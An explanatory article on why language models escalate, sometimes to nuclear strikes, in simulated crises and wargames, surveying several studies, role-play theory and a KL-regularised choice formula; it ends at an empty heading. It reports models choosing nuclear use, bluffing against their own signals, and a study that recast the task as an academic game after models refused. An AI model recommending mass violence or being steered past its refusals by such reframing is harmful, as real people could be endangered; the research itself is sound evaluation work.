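# Goal-directed and imitative behaviour of language models in strategy games and simulated conflicts

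## What is the difference between pursuing a goal and imitating someone who does?

Researchers have begun to put large language models in command of imaginary states in simulated international crises. The models often escalate, sometimes as far as nuclear war, and researchers disagree about why. A model may escalate because doing so serves an objective it is pursuing, because it is reproducing the way people write about conflict, or because the rules of the game reward aggression. These explanations call for different remedies, and a transcript of the game rarely shows which is right.

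Some of the vocabulary comes from military planning. A wargame is a simulated conflict in which players make decisions under rules and an adjudicator, such as a human umpire or a computer program, determines the results. Escalation is a move to a more severe form of conflict, such as from threats to force or from conventional to nuclear weapons. An escalation ladder lists the possible actions in order of severity. The American strategist Herman Kahn made the idea famous in the 1960s with a ladder of 44 rungs, from a nominal crisis to all-out nuclear war. A ladder ranks actions only by severity, and whether a severe action leads to victory or ruin depends on the rest of the game.

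Suppose a language model commands one of two nuclear powers in such a game, and its rival has just seized a disputed island. The model orders a nuclear strike on a naval base "to restore deterrence", that is, to make the rival afraid to attack again. The order could come from a system that seeks victory, has compared the strike with a blockade and with negotiation, and has found that the strike gives it the best chance of winning. The strike would then be an instrumental strategy, an action chosen because it helps achieve a further objective.

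The same order could come from a system that continues a familiar kind of text. In Cold War histories, staff papers and thrillers, leaders who have suffered a blow and talk about deterrence tend to strike back. A system trained on many such texts would order a strike because one usually comes next in them, and its stated reason would come from the same texts.

Here, goal-directed behaviour means behaviour that changes as needed to bring about an outcome when circumstances or payoffs change (a payoff is what an outcome is worth to a player under the game's scoring). Imitative behaviour reproduces what the training text makes likely in a situation, whether or not it serves an outcome. If the umpire announced that any state using nuclear weapons would lose at once, a player seeking victory would drop a planned nuclear strike. An imitator might drop it too, because the announcement is part of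 the text the model continues, but only if such an announcement made restraint the more likely continuation.

### Where imitation and pursuit could come from

According to Berger and Dung's *Mask or Mind?* (2026), developers train current language models in three stages: on large collections of internet text, then on high-quality examples of dialogue, and then with reinforcement learning.

During pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text from the internet. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes what the model learns as a conditional probability distribution, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), which gives the probability of each possible next token given all the tokens so far. To generate text, a program repeatedly draws a token from this distribution and appends it to the text. A model that has only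 been pre-trained is called a base model.

In a hypothetical example, a base model reads a passage about a humiliated president and a second missile launch. It might give a 60 per cent chance to continuations in which the president retaliates, 30 per cent to hesitation and 10 per cent to an offer of talks. Over many runs, the president will then retaliate about six times in ten, whether or not this helps the country. Payoffs affect these probabilities only to the extent that the text mentions them and the people who wrote similar texts took them into account.

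The pseudonymous researcher janus (2022) pointed out in *Simulators* that nobody samples the model's output or evaluates its consequences during pre-training. This stage therefore doesn't favour text that has one effect on the world over text that has another, which makes it the natural source of imitation.

This imitation can be much more sophisticated than copying, because so much writing records people pursuing goals. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks a former colleague to recommend her for a job, not knowing that the colleague wants it too. To continue the story well, a model has to represent what each of them believes and wants. Similarly, to write a passable continuation of a general's memoirs, it would need to come up with plans that suit the terrain.

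A model trained on example dialogues still learns to predict text, but the text is narrowed to good answers from an assistant, so it becomes a more specialised imitator. Reinforcement learning changes the task. The model produces whole answers or sequences of actions, which are then scored, and training makes the kinds that scored well more likely.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score represents human approval. People compare pairs of answers, and developers usually train a second model on those comparisons to score new answers. RLHF might only improve the language model's imitation of a helpful adviser. It might also make the language model pursue an outcome, but that outcome would be a favourable rating, and winning a war would contribute to that only if the raters liked warlike answers.

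Developers also use reinforcement learning on task outcomes, scoring a model on whether, for example, its program passed the tests or it won the match. Training then strengthens whatever led to success, including moves that no human wrote down. This stage is the most likely to produce pursuit of an outcome, if any does. But it may produce only a habit, such as a manoeuvre that won in training and persists after it has stopped working. By contrast, *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) summarises a usage from psychology in which goal-directed behaviour means choosing actions according to their outcomes. A model that learned to pass coding tests was not trained to win a war, and what it carries over from one to the other is an empirical question.

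Most of the chatbots that researchers test in wargames have gone through several of these stages. Their training history is therefore consistent with both explanations of the nuclear order, and isn't enough to tell which is correct.

### The role-play view

Shanahan and colleagues propose describing a chatbot as playing a part. Before the user types anything, hidden text introduces a conversation with an assistant of a certain character, and the model continues the text as that character would. The user's words then add to or override the description, so a conversation can lead the chatbot into a part its designers never intended. The parts come from novels, screenplays, biographies and news reports. Shanahan and colleagues mention the rejected lover and the rogue AI that attacks humans to protect itself. The general who insists that the enemy understands only force is surely just as familiar.

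Shanahan and colleagues think a chatbot is more like an improvising actor than a stage actor who studies one part and sticks to it. They explain why with the game of 20 questions. A person who plays it picks an object and answers accordingly, but a chatbot generates each answer to fit the earlier ones without ever picking an object. If the user asks for the reveal a second time, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well. They describe the chatbot as maintaining a "superposition" of characters, meaning a distribution over all those that fit the text so far.

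A simulated leader's war aims may be equally unsettled. If a researcher rewinds the game by one turn and samples again, the output might give a different motive for the same strike, such as revenge or retaking the island instead of restoring deterrence, and each motive would be consistent with everything the leader had said before.

On this view the character may have beliefs and ambitions while the underlying model has none; it is "role-play all the way down". *Simulators* contains a more general version of the idea, which janus calls the prediction orthogonality thesis. A model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents with any objectives and any degree of skill, up to the limit of the model's own power. Better prediction therefore need not make the simulated leaders better strategists. People in the training text are often irrational or bound by habit, and an accurate predictor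 reproduces their mistakes. It may even predict a character's failure because the story makes that failure likely. *Simulators* gives the example of an ambitious villain whose hubris predictably leads to a fatal oversight. A simulated commander could make a disastrous decision for the same reason.

janus doubts that the model even wants to play its parts well, and treats that claim as an additional hypothesis. An agent that valued accurate prediction would have reason to make its text easier to predict and to resist being switched off, but pre-training encourages neither behaviour.

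The argument is strongest for base models, which are not what most people use. Shanahan and colleagues confine their case to the base model, call the effect of reinforcement learning on it unclear, and allow that the line between the simulator and its characters may start to break down. Marks and colleagues extend the view to finished chatbots. In their account, training after pre-training refines one character, the Assistant, whose traits explain much of what the chatbot does. They leave open whether those traits explain all of it. The model might have goals of its own and play the Assistant to further them, or it might resemble an operating system that runs the character and has no goals.

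The difference matters most for extreme actions. As Berger and Dung point out, an agent with a broad goal, such as making as much money as possible by any means, has an incentive to go to extremes. How far a role-player goes should depend substantially on which characters it simulates. If those characters do not optimise fully for their goals, the role-player will pass up drastic steps even where they would be a rational way to achieve those goals. Conversely, it seems that a role-player whose characters include many reckless leaders could launch missiles where an agent competently pursuing victory would hold back.

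### The intentional stance

We can speak of a system's goals without first settling what goes on inside it. In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Dennett (1971) considered how someone playing against a chess computer might predict its moves. The player could trace the electricity through the circuits (the physical stance) or work through the program (the design stance), but both were hopeless in practice for the best machines of the time. It worked better to ask which move would be most rational, given the goals of chess and the information available to the computer, an approach Dennett calls the intentional stance.

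Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes how to predict an object's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent. The observer works out what beliefs and desires the object ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, and then predicts that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs. In the earlier paper, Dennett left aside whether the chess computer really has beliefs and desires, since the predictions are the same either way. *True Believers* goes further and claims that any system for which this strategy yields many reliable predictions is a believer in the fullest sense of the word.

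In the wargame, the stance replaces a question about the model's inner life with one about forecasts. An observer assumes that the simulated leader has the goal of winning and checks whether this predicts its moves, in unfamiliar positions as well as familiar ones. If it does, the observer can justifiably say the leader has that goal. But if the observer predicts the moves better by asking what would happen next in a Cold War novel, the goal of winning doesn't explain them.

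Dennett applies the intentional stance broadly, to thermostats and even to lightning, which "wants" the best path to the ground. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. Role-play raises a more specific difficulty, which Berger and Dung call the problem of similarity. An excellent role-player behaves much like the agent it plays, so an observer who ascribes goals will predict both equally well. They discuss a suggestion by the philosopher David Chalmers that persistence distinguishes the two. If a system never drops a character and always does what the character would do, then judged by its behaviour, it has that character's goals. Someone who locates goals in internal mechanisms can still reject this conclusion.

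Role-play can be goal-directed under the definition given above. Shanahan and colleagues imagine a chatbot playing a dishonest car dealer. To play the part properly, it must lie about the car's age to a buyer who knows only the mileage, and about the mileage to a buyer who knows only the age. It adapts its behaviour to the circumstances to bring about a sale, because the role demands it. A model playing a president could likewise tailor a nuclear threat to the enemy's weak points.

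### Three senses of having a goal

When people say a model "has a goal", they may mean that the goal is its own, that it has adopted one from a prompt, or that it is playing a character who has one.

A goal is the model's own if it shapes behaviour across many prompts, including prompts that don't mention it. Marks and colleagues define an agent roughly as something that prefers some futures to others, predicts the results of its actions and acts to bring about the futures it prefers. A model with dominance as its own goal would pursue it whether its instructions were to seek victory or peace, and might do so under several personas.

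An adopted goal comes from the instructions. If a researcher writes "maximise your country's score", the model may plan flexibly for a high score, revise the plan when the enemy moves and order a strike as the best available way to raise the score. This behaviour is fully goal-directed, but the researcher supplied the goal, and a different instruction would have given the model a different one. A strike under these conditions is evidence about how the model carries out instructions and what the score rewards, but it does not show that the model favours war.

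When a language model imitates someone pursuing a goal, the goal belongs to the character. For example, a prompt might describe a president who has sworn never to give up any territory. A faithful portrayal could include tactical skill, but it could equally include pride and lead the model to reject a settlement that would have won the game.

A model can also pursue one goal by imitating someone who pursues another. Berger and Dung discuss an interpretation in which a model takes a fictional scenario as an instruction to join in the storytelling. In that case, the model's goal is to write a convincing scene, and the president's desire to win is part of the story. The two goals may conflict, since a convincing scene may require a launch that loses the war.

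A wargame prompt can name a country, describe its leader and state a goal. If the model then orders a nuclear strike, it might be pursuing the goal, imitating the leader, or showing a tendency it would have without either instruction. Its output could include the words "to restore deterrence" in all three cases, so that explanation alone wouldn't distinguish them.

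## What have language models done in simulated crises?

Several experiments have had language models make decisions in simulated crises. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), an early example, simulated eight nations named after colours, with goals and histories loosely modelled on real countries. Some nations wanted to overturn the existing world order and others wanted to preserve it. In each simulation, a single model made the decisions for all eight over 14 turns, each representing a day. On every turn, each nation wrote a short private analysis and then chose up to three actions from a menu of 27, which ranged from trade agreements to cyberattacks and nuclear strikes. It could also send any number of messages. Another model, GPT-3.5, then summarised the consequences. The researchers told the models playing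 the nations that their actions would have real-world consequences and didn't mention that this was a simulation.

Rivera and colleagues tested four models trained with some form of RLHF (GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2 and Llama-2-Chat) and one base model, GPT-4-Base. They ran each model ten times from each of three starting points: a neutral world, one where a nation had just invaded another, and one where a nation had just carried out a cyberattack. They then sorted the actions by severity and combined them into an escalation score, which is higher for more severe actions.

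All five models escalated in some form, most of them even from the neutral start. The nations tended to get into arms races, and sharp escalations came with little warning. Nuclear strikes were rare overall, but GPT-4-Base ordered them much more often than the four tuned models did. GPT-4-Base was also the closest of the five to a pure imitator of text, which suggests that escalation need not come from a learned drive to win.

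The gap has more than one possible cause. GPT-4-Base lacked the training that discourages harmful answers, but it could also take in only a limited amount of text at once, so the researchers left out the record of past actions and gave it only summaries of their consequences. They report that this didn't significantly change the results. Ten runs is also a small sample for measuring rare events. A model that ordered a nuclear strike in one simulation out of twenty, on average, would order none in ten simulations about 60 per cent of the time.

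Rivera and colleagues had no human players, so their results can't show whether people would have been more careful. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave people and models the same simulated crisis. They recruited 214 people with backgrounds in the military, government, intelligence or academia and divided them into 48 teams. The teams advised the American president during a fictional confrontation near Taiwan between many small Chinese militia vessels and an American carrier group. They were told to protect American service members, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalating the crisis, in order of priority. On the first move, they set rules for the use of force, including for a new AI-enabled weapon. By the second, the weapon had misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and the teams had to plan a response. Across the two moves, they could choose from 21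 actions, none of them nuclear.

GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each played 80 games in every version of the experiment. In each game, the model wrote a discussion among six imaginary players and then gave the players' decision. For 16 of the 21 actions, there was no statistically significant difference between how often GPT-3.5 and the human teams chose them. The same was true of ten actions for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o.

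The remaining differences were mixed. The models were more inclined than the experts to order their forces to "hold fire unless fired upon", but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to use the AI weapon for automated targeting. The human teams were often aggressive too. Even after a de-escalatory first move, they had a 65 per cent chance of acting aggressively on the second, compared with 73 to 86 per cent for the simulated teams.

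Other results bear on imitation. Simulated teams became more aggressive when the model wrote out a discussion before deciding, although the crisis was the same. Lamparth and colleagues found that describing every member of a team as a strict pacifist, or every member as an aggressive sociopath, made no statistically significant difference to the decisions. The models were not imitating these characters convincingly, since a convincing pacifist would surely choose differently from a convincing sociopath. The simulated players also rarely disagreed with one another, even when the instructions stressed that they should.

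### A nuclear tournament

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set three newer models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, against one another in longer games with nuclear weapons. Their developers have since replaced all three. Each pair met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

One player led State Alpha, which had better technology and 1,944 nuclear warheads. The other led State Beta, which had a larger army but only 347 warheads. Payne drew on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960 for both the states and their leaders, a young, image-conscious president and an unpredictable premier who liked dramatic gestures.

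On each turn, a model first assessed the situation and its opponent, then predicted the opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action. It used the signal to announce what it intended to do, but it could bluff by choosing a different action. Both players moved at the same time, so neither could see the other's signal or action for that turn before choosing its own.

The models chose their actions from an escalation ladder with 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Payne assigned each option a value between −95 and 1,000 but showed the models only the descriptions. A player could win outright by gaining enough territory, and the player who made the more severe move usually gained some.

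The table shows how often each model reached four nuclear thresholds. Tactical nuclear weapons are for military targets in or near the fighting, while strategic ones threaten the enemy's homeland and cities.

| Model | Nuclear signalling (125 or above) | Tactical use (450 or above) | Strategic threat (850 or above) | Strategic nuclear war (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
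| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

These percentages come from a small sample. Each model played 14 sides, counting both sides of its game against itself, so 7 per cent represents one side of one game. The figures are also based on the moves that took effect, which weren't always the moves the models had chosen.

In 20 of the 21 games (95 per cent), at least one player reached 450 or above on the ladder. Payne calls this tactical nuclear use, which is slightly too strong because the category includes two higher moves that only threaten a strategic strike. Payne counts three such threats made without anyone having used a nuclear weapon, but most of the 20 games clearly went well beyond threats. In the one game that stayed below 450, GPT-5.2 played itself for all 40 turns, and neither side did more than announce that it was considering nuclear weapons.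 When Claude played itself, the game turned nuclear on the fourth turn and was over by the seventh.

Claude was the most consistent of the three. It often threatened the enemy's cities but never attacked them. Its actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time at the lower levels of the ladder. When the stakes rose, it often did more than it had signalled, including 70 per cent of the time for actions between 200 and 500. Gemini's actions matched its signals only half the time overall. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of 268 nuclear moves.

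Eight of the 30 options involved giving something up, starting with a symbolic gesture of restraint, and no model ever chose any of them. The mildest move the models made was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which they chose 45 times, or 6.9 per cent of the time. Payne finds the lack of concessions puzzling and suggests that training may make escalation easier to learn than capitulation, or that the models may have treated any concession as disastrous for their reputation. Another explanation is that the game discouraged concessions. A player who made one while the opponent advanced would lose territory, and several of the briefings warned that any sign of weakness would set off a cascade of defections or challenges. Both a player trying to win and an imitator continuing the story would therefore have had reason to avoid concessions.

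### GPT-5.2 under deadlines

Nine of the games had no deadline apart from the 40-turn limit. In the other twelve, the briefing set a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and if neither side had won by then, the side with more territory won. On average, Claude and Gemini acted about as severely with a deadline as without one, but GPT-5.2's behaviour changed greatly.

| Model | Open-ended games won | Deadline games won | Mean action, open-ended | Mean action, deadline |
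|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 187 | 198 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 183 | 180 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 78 | 200 |

Excluding games that models played against themselves, GPT-5.2 won none of its four open-ended games and six of its eight games with deadlines. A change of opponents doesn't explain this, because it lost all three open-ended games against Claude and won all three with deadlines. Chance is an unlikely explanation, but a possible one. If the six wins had fallen at random among the twelve games, GPT-5.2 would have lost all four open-ended games about 3 per cent of the time. Its behaviour also changed in a way that is harder to attribute to chance, as it reached the tactical threshold on one of the six sides it played without a deadline and on all eight that it played with one.

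In one deadline game, two states competed for mineral deposits, and whichever controlled more territory after 15 turns would get all of them. GPT-5.2 was behind Claude on the last turn, chose a tactical nuclear strike and won. This fits the definition of goal-directed behaviour, since the model held back while it had time to recover and used a nuclear weapon when it was about to lose for good. It could also be imitation, since a thriller with a deadline might end the same way.

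The two sets of games differed in their scenarios as well as their deadlines. The open-ended games were about a test of an alliance or a contest between a rising and a declining power. The deadline games were about scarce minerals, a military standoff, a regime whose enemy meant to overthrow it, and an enemy that seemed to be preparing a nuclear first strike. In the first-strike scenario, the briefing warned that failing to act pre-emptively meant certain destruction and that success required "decisive nuclear action". The briefing for the threatened regime acknowledged the nuclear taboo but added that all options had to be considered.

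Payne acknowledges in a footnote that the tournament can't fully separate the effects of the deadlines from those of the scenarios, but argues that the deadlines are the likelier cause because each model's style was consistent across scenarios. The steady averages of Claude and Gemini give this some support, because briefings that encouraged violence should have affected them too. But those two models were already acting severely in the open-ended games, so they had much less room to change than GPT-5.2.

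A clean test would use the same briefing with and without a deadline. Payne mentions a comparison of this kind, in which GPT-5.2 held back in the first-strike scenario during earlier rounds without an enforced deadline. But Payne gives no numbers for it, and the scenario isn't among the tournament's nine open-ended games.

Payne hypothesises that RLHF made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate and that a sufficiently urgent situation can overcome this reluctance, although no one outside OpenAI can prove it. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports a similar pattern in other AI simulations. Sides tended to turn to nuclear weapons when they were about to lose a conventional war, and nuclear use usually remained limited.

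### Accidents and press coverage

Payne built accidents into the game to represent the fog of war. Whenever a player chose a move at the level of nuclear signalling or above, the program had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with a move one to three rungs higher. The player learned that the change was an accident, but the opponent saw only the more severe move. At least one accident happened in 18 of the 21 games.

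A figure like that follows almost automatically from the rule. If a game contains 20 nuclear-level moves, each with a 10 per cent chance of an accident, at least one accident will happen about 88 per cent of the time. The program imposed these accidents at random, but TechSpot reported that in 86 per cent of simulations the models "chose actions that exceeded what their own reasoning described as appropriate". New Scientist was more accurate in describing an action "escalating higher than the AI intended to, based on its reasoning", but this was easy to misread because it didn't explain that the game had caused the escalation. Slashdot's *AIs Can't Stop Recommending Nuclear Strikes* brought New Scientist's wording to more readers.

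Accidents occurred in 46 turns. The prompts invited the models to consider telling the opponent what had happened, but no model explicitly did so. The models also tended to interpret the opponent's accidents as deliberate aggression.

Accidents also caused both of GPT-5.2's full-scale nuclear wars. In one game, it chose a final nuclear warning, at 950 on the ladder, and an accident moved it up one rung to 1,000. In the other, it chose a campaign of several tactical strikes, at 725, and an accident moved it up three rungs, the most that the rules allowed. GPT-5.2 never chose strategic nuclear war itself, so the 14 per cent in the table for that threshold comes entirely from accidents. Payne writes that Gemini was annihilated in both games, so accidents may also have contributed to two of GPT-5.2's six deadline wins.

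Inconsistent accounts of Payne's simulations have misled readers about whether models chose all-out nuclear war or reached it by accident. Payne writes in a few footnotes that GPT-5.2 "chose" strategic nuclear war, which contradicts the main text. King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), describes GPT-5.2 climbing to the highest nuclear thresholds but doesn't mention accidents. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* attributes every all-out nuclear war to accidents, but Gemini deliberately chose one on the fourth turn of a first-strike game against GPT-5.2.

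Under a deadline, GPT-5.2 chose a campaign of tactical nuclear strikes. This was an extreme choice, even if the model described the strikes as strictly limited to military targets. But it did not go as far as attacking cities, even though it faced defeat.

### Milder results from other designs

Payne's tournament had no human players either. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with groups of students in the United States who had taken part in four crisis simulations for their courses. Three were about international tensions in the Middle East, around Taiwan and in the Arctic, and the fourth was about an American wildfire. Each group represented a country or organisation and chose one economic, one security and one political action per round from a fixed menu. The wildfire simulation had one round and the others had two.

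In the first round, the models chose the same action as the students between 25 and 54 per cent of the time. Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched them most often. In the second round, agreement fell to between 16 and 33 per cent. All six models chose significantly more severe actions than in the first round, and the students' choices also became more severe.

Solopova and colleagues suggest that models and people start from similar rules of thumb and then update their strategies differently. A simpler possibility is that the models diverged from the students in the second round because they lacked information the students had gained from the first. The students heard and discussed the first-round results before choosing again, but under the published prompt, the model decides both rounds for every actor in a single answer.

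The models' explanations were overwhelmingly about stability, cooperation and reducing risk, even as their actions became more severe. GPT-4o sorted the explanations into categories. The most common category, with roughly a third of the explanations, covered both de-escalation and deterrence, so a leader who attacked "to restore deterrence" could be grouped with one who wanted to avoid a war.

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked models for a single recommendation instead of having them play a game. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied which country the model was advising and added sentences that raised the pressure, which produced 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, for about 380,000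 responses. In the escalation scenarios, the model could recommend not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force.

Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers to these scenarios, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were much more common. The combined rate of threats and use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. In the scenarios about acquiring nuclear weapons, the models chose not to acquire them in at least 99 per cent of answers.

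The models often answered the same prompt differently from run to run. All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, and on 24 per cent a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. DeepSeek was the least consistent, and 78 per cent of its nuclear answers came from prompts on which it also gave non-nuclear ones. Some variation is to be expected, because the researchers sampled the answers with some randomness and shuffled the options every time. A player with a clear objective might also give different answers when two options seem about equally good. Still, these results make it risky to infer a model's strategy from one run of a long game, because an early choice that could easily have gone the other way affects the rest of the game.

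Jensen and colleagues also found that the models recommended nuclear options in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. The difference could reflect the countries' real strategic positions or how people write about them, and the study's design doesn't separate these explanations.

The pressure sentences that Jensen and colleagues added come closer to Payne's deadlines. One said that the country's survival was at stake, and the other raised the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike. Together, they increased the rate at which models chose nuclear options by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM, with no significant effect on the other five models. The change for GPT-5.2 is small compared with the one in Payne's tournament, which suggests that alarming language alone doesn't explain the deadline results.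 However, two added sentences are much weaker than a whole briefing about an imminent attack, and a multiple-choice question has no last turn on which a player is about to lose.

The benchmark is limited because the models did not face the consequences of their recommendations or respond to an opponent, and there were no human answers for comparison. The fixed options were also incomplete. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of prompts, the models chose it in 12 of 64 answers to escalation scenarios. Most of the alternatives they proposed across the benchmark combined existing options or attached conditions to them, such as diplomacy backed by pressure.

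### A strike with no possible retaliation

Newer models may still launch nuclear weapons in some settings, despite the low rate of nuclear use in the benchmark. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models a single decision at the end of a ten-round contest for a fictional resource. The prompt included the first nine rounds, so every model faced the same history. The model advised the only country with nuclear weapons, which had already armed them. A launch would eliminate the opponent and win the game immediately, with no possibility of retaliation. Several models refused to answer when asked directly about nuclear use, so Touchent presented the task as an academic game. Touchent also told the model that its leaders expected it to win. The prompt didn't mention civilians or ethics.

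Touchent varied how much the country needed the launch. In one version, the country was losing badly and only a launch could save it. In another, the two sides were level. In the third, the country was far ahead and would win without launching. The table shows how often five of the models launched in English, with 30 runs in each case.

| Model | Losing | Level | Winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
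| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 93% | 40% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 33% | 7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 100% | 53% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The other four models launched in 79 to 100 per cent of runs, depending on the version. GPT-5.2 launched every time, even when it was sure to win without launching. The same model recommended nuclear use in under 2 per cent of its answers in Jensen and colleagues' study and never chose strategic nuclear war in Payne's tournament.

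The settings differed in ways that could affect either a strategist or an imitator. In Touchent's setting, launching carried no risk and guaranteed victory. Payne's players faced an opponent with nuclear weapons, and the benchmark had no victory condition. A player pursuing victory would take these differences into account. An imitator would also respond to how the prompts were written. Touchent's read like the rules of a board game, in which players routinely make the winning move without thinking about the dead, while the benchmark's resembled a policy briefing.

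Claude Opus 4.6 is the clearest case of restraint that depends on the situation. It launched nuclear weapons in 27 of 30 runs when nothing else could prevent defeat, and in none of the 60 runs in the other two versions. When the sides were level, a launch would have guaranteed a victory that was otherwise uncertain, so the model wasn't simply maximising its chance of winning. Its choices look more like those of a player who wants to win but will use nuclear weapons only as a last resort. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed no such pattern. It launched three times when nothing else could prevent defeat and ten times when the sides were level, though the difference could be due to chance.

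The models' decisions changed with the language as well as the stakes. When the sides were level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 per cent of runs in English and 17 per cent in Japanese, though the rules and payoffs were the same.

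## How could pursuit of victory be told apart from imitation?

Touchent's results are mixed. Some models' decisions changed with the stakes, and some changed when only the language of the prompt did. Researchers also disagree about why models escalate in wargames, attributing it to the models' dispositions, the text the models learned from, or the games' objectives.

Payne emphasises the models' dispositions. In the tournament's alliance scenario, a game between Claude and Gemini reached a strategic nuclear threat, at 850 on the ladder, and ended after 16 turns. In the same scenario, GPT-5.2 played a restrained 40-turn game against itself. Payne concludes that which model was playing mattered more than the structure of the situation, though this comparison rests on one game per pairing. Payne also argues that training can change what a model is trying to achieve, since GPT-5.2 often acted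 as if avoiding escalation mattered more than winning. If dispositions explain escalation, different models should behave differently in the same game, and each should keep its habits when the game's goals and wording change.

*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) suggests that models may escalate because of the text they were trained on. Published work on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats, commitment and resolve, and much less about backing down or living with defeat. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on others believing them, while the doubts that officials express in private rarely reach the training data. Panda and Reddie call this explanation plausible but admit that reasoning about such influences is very uncertain. If it is right, models trained on similar text should escalate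 in similar ways, and they should escalate most when a prompt resembles the strategic literature. Payne also allows that Cold War writing may have led the models to treat tactical nuclear weapons as usable.

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) suspect that the game itself causes models to escalate. They are analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. In a few runs of their own wargame, the models avoided war until one side received an explicit objective. If the game is the cause, the same model should escalate or hold back depending on its objective, and other competent players, including people, should do much the same. League and Dawson say they did too few runs to rule out the other explanations.

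### A formula for imitation and winning

All three explanations could be partly true, and a formula from research on game-playing programs helps to show how they combine. It describes a player who tries to get a high payoff without straying too far from what an imitator would do. The player chooses its probabilities so as to make this quantity as large as possible:

Σ π(a)·u(a) − λ·KL(π‖τ)

Here a is an action, such as a nuclear strike, and π(a) is the probability that the player chooses it. The payoff the player expects from that action is u(a), so Σ π(a)·u(a), summed over all actions, is the player's expected payoff. The imitation policy τ gives the probability τ(a) that a pure imitator would choose each action. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(π‖τ) = Σ π(a)·log[π(a)/τ(a)], measures how far the player's choices depart from the imitator's. It is zero when the two match and positive otherwise.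 The positive number λ is the penalty for each unit of departure.

The solution is

π(a) = τ(a)·exp(u(a)/λ) / Z

where exp is the exponential function and Z is the sum of τ(a)·exp(u(a)/λ) over all the actions, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The player starts from the imitator's probabilities, raises those of actions that pay well and lowers those of actions that pay badly. When λ is very large, the payoffs hardly matter and the player imitates. As λ approaches zero, the player almost always takes the action with the highest payoff. An action that the imitator would never choose keeps a probability of zero, however well it pays.

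The proof starts by taking the logarithm of the solution, π*, and rearranging to get u(a) = λ·[log π*(a) − log τ(a) + log Z]. Substituting this into the original quantity gives λ·log Z − λ·KL(π‖π*). The player can't change λ·log Z, and the divergence is never negative, so the player maximises the quantity by choosing π = π*, which makes the divergence zero. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a version of this proof for whole sequences of states.

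Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, applied this trade-off to Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players move at the same time, to build a program that was both strong and human-like. Their method, piKL, takes τ from a network trained to predict human moves, estimates payoffs by looking ahead, and uses λ to set the balance between the two. If τ gives every action the same probability, the method reduces to quantal response, an older economic model in which people choose better actions more often but still make mistakes.

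Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) showed in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the same formula describes RLHF. Here, a is a whole piece of text, τ is the model before RLHF, u is the score for human approval, and the weight of the penalty for departing from τ is written β instead of λ. The penalty keeps the language varied. Without it, the ideal result of training would be a model that produced only the highest-scoring text. The formula describes the intended result of this training, and a chatbot needn't calculate anything like it when it plays a wargame.

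RLHF makes it harder to decide between Payne's explanation and Panda and Reddie's. Suppose RLHF gave a model a reluctance to use nuclear weapons equivalent to losing three points. Subtracting 3 from the payoff of a nuclear strike has the same effect as multiplying the imitator's probability of a strike by exp(−3/λ) and rescaling. The model's choices in a single game therefore can't show whether its restraint is a preference from human ratings or a habit from text. Comparing a base model with its RLHF version would be more informative, because both learned from the same text in pre-training.

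### A worked example

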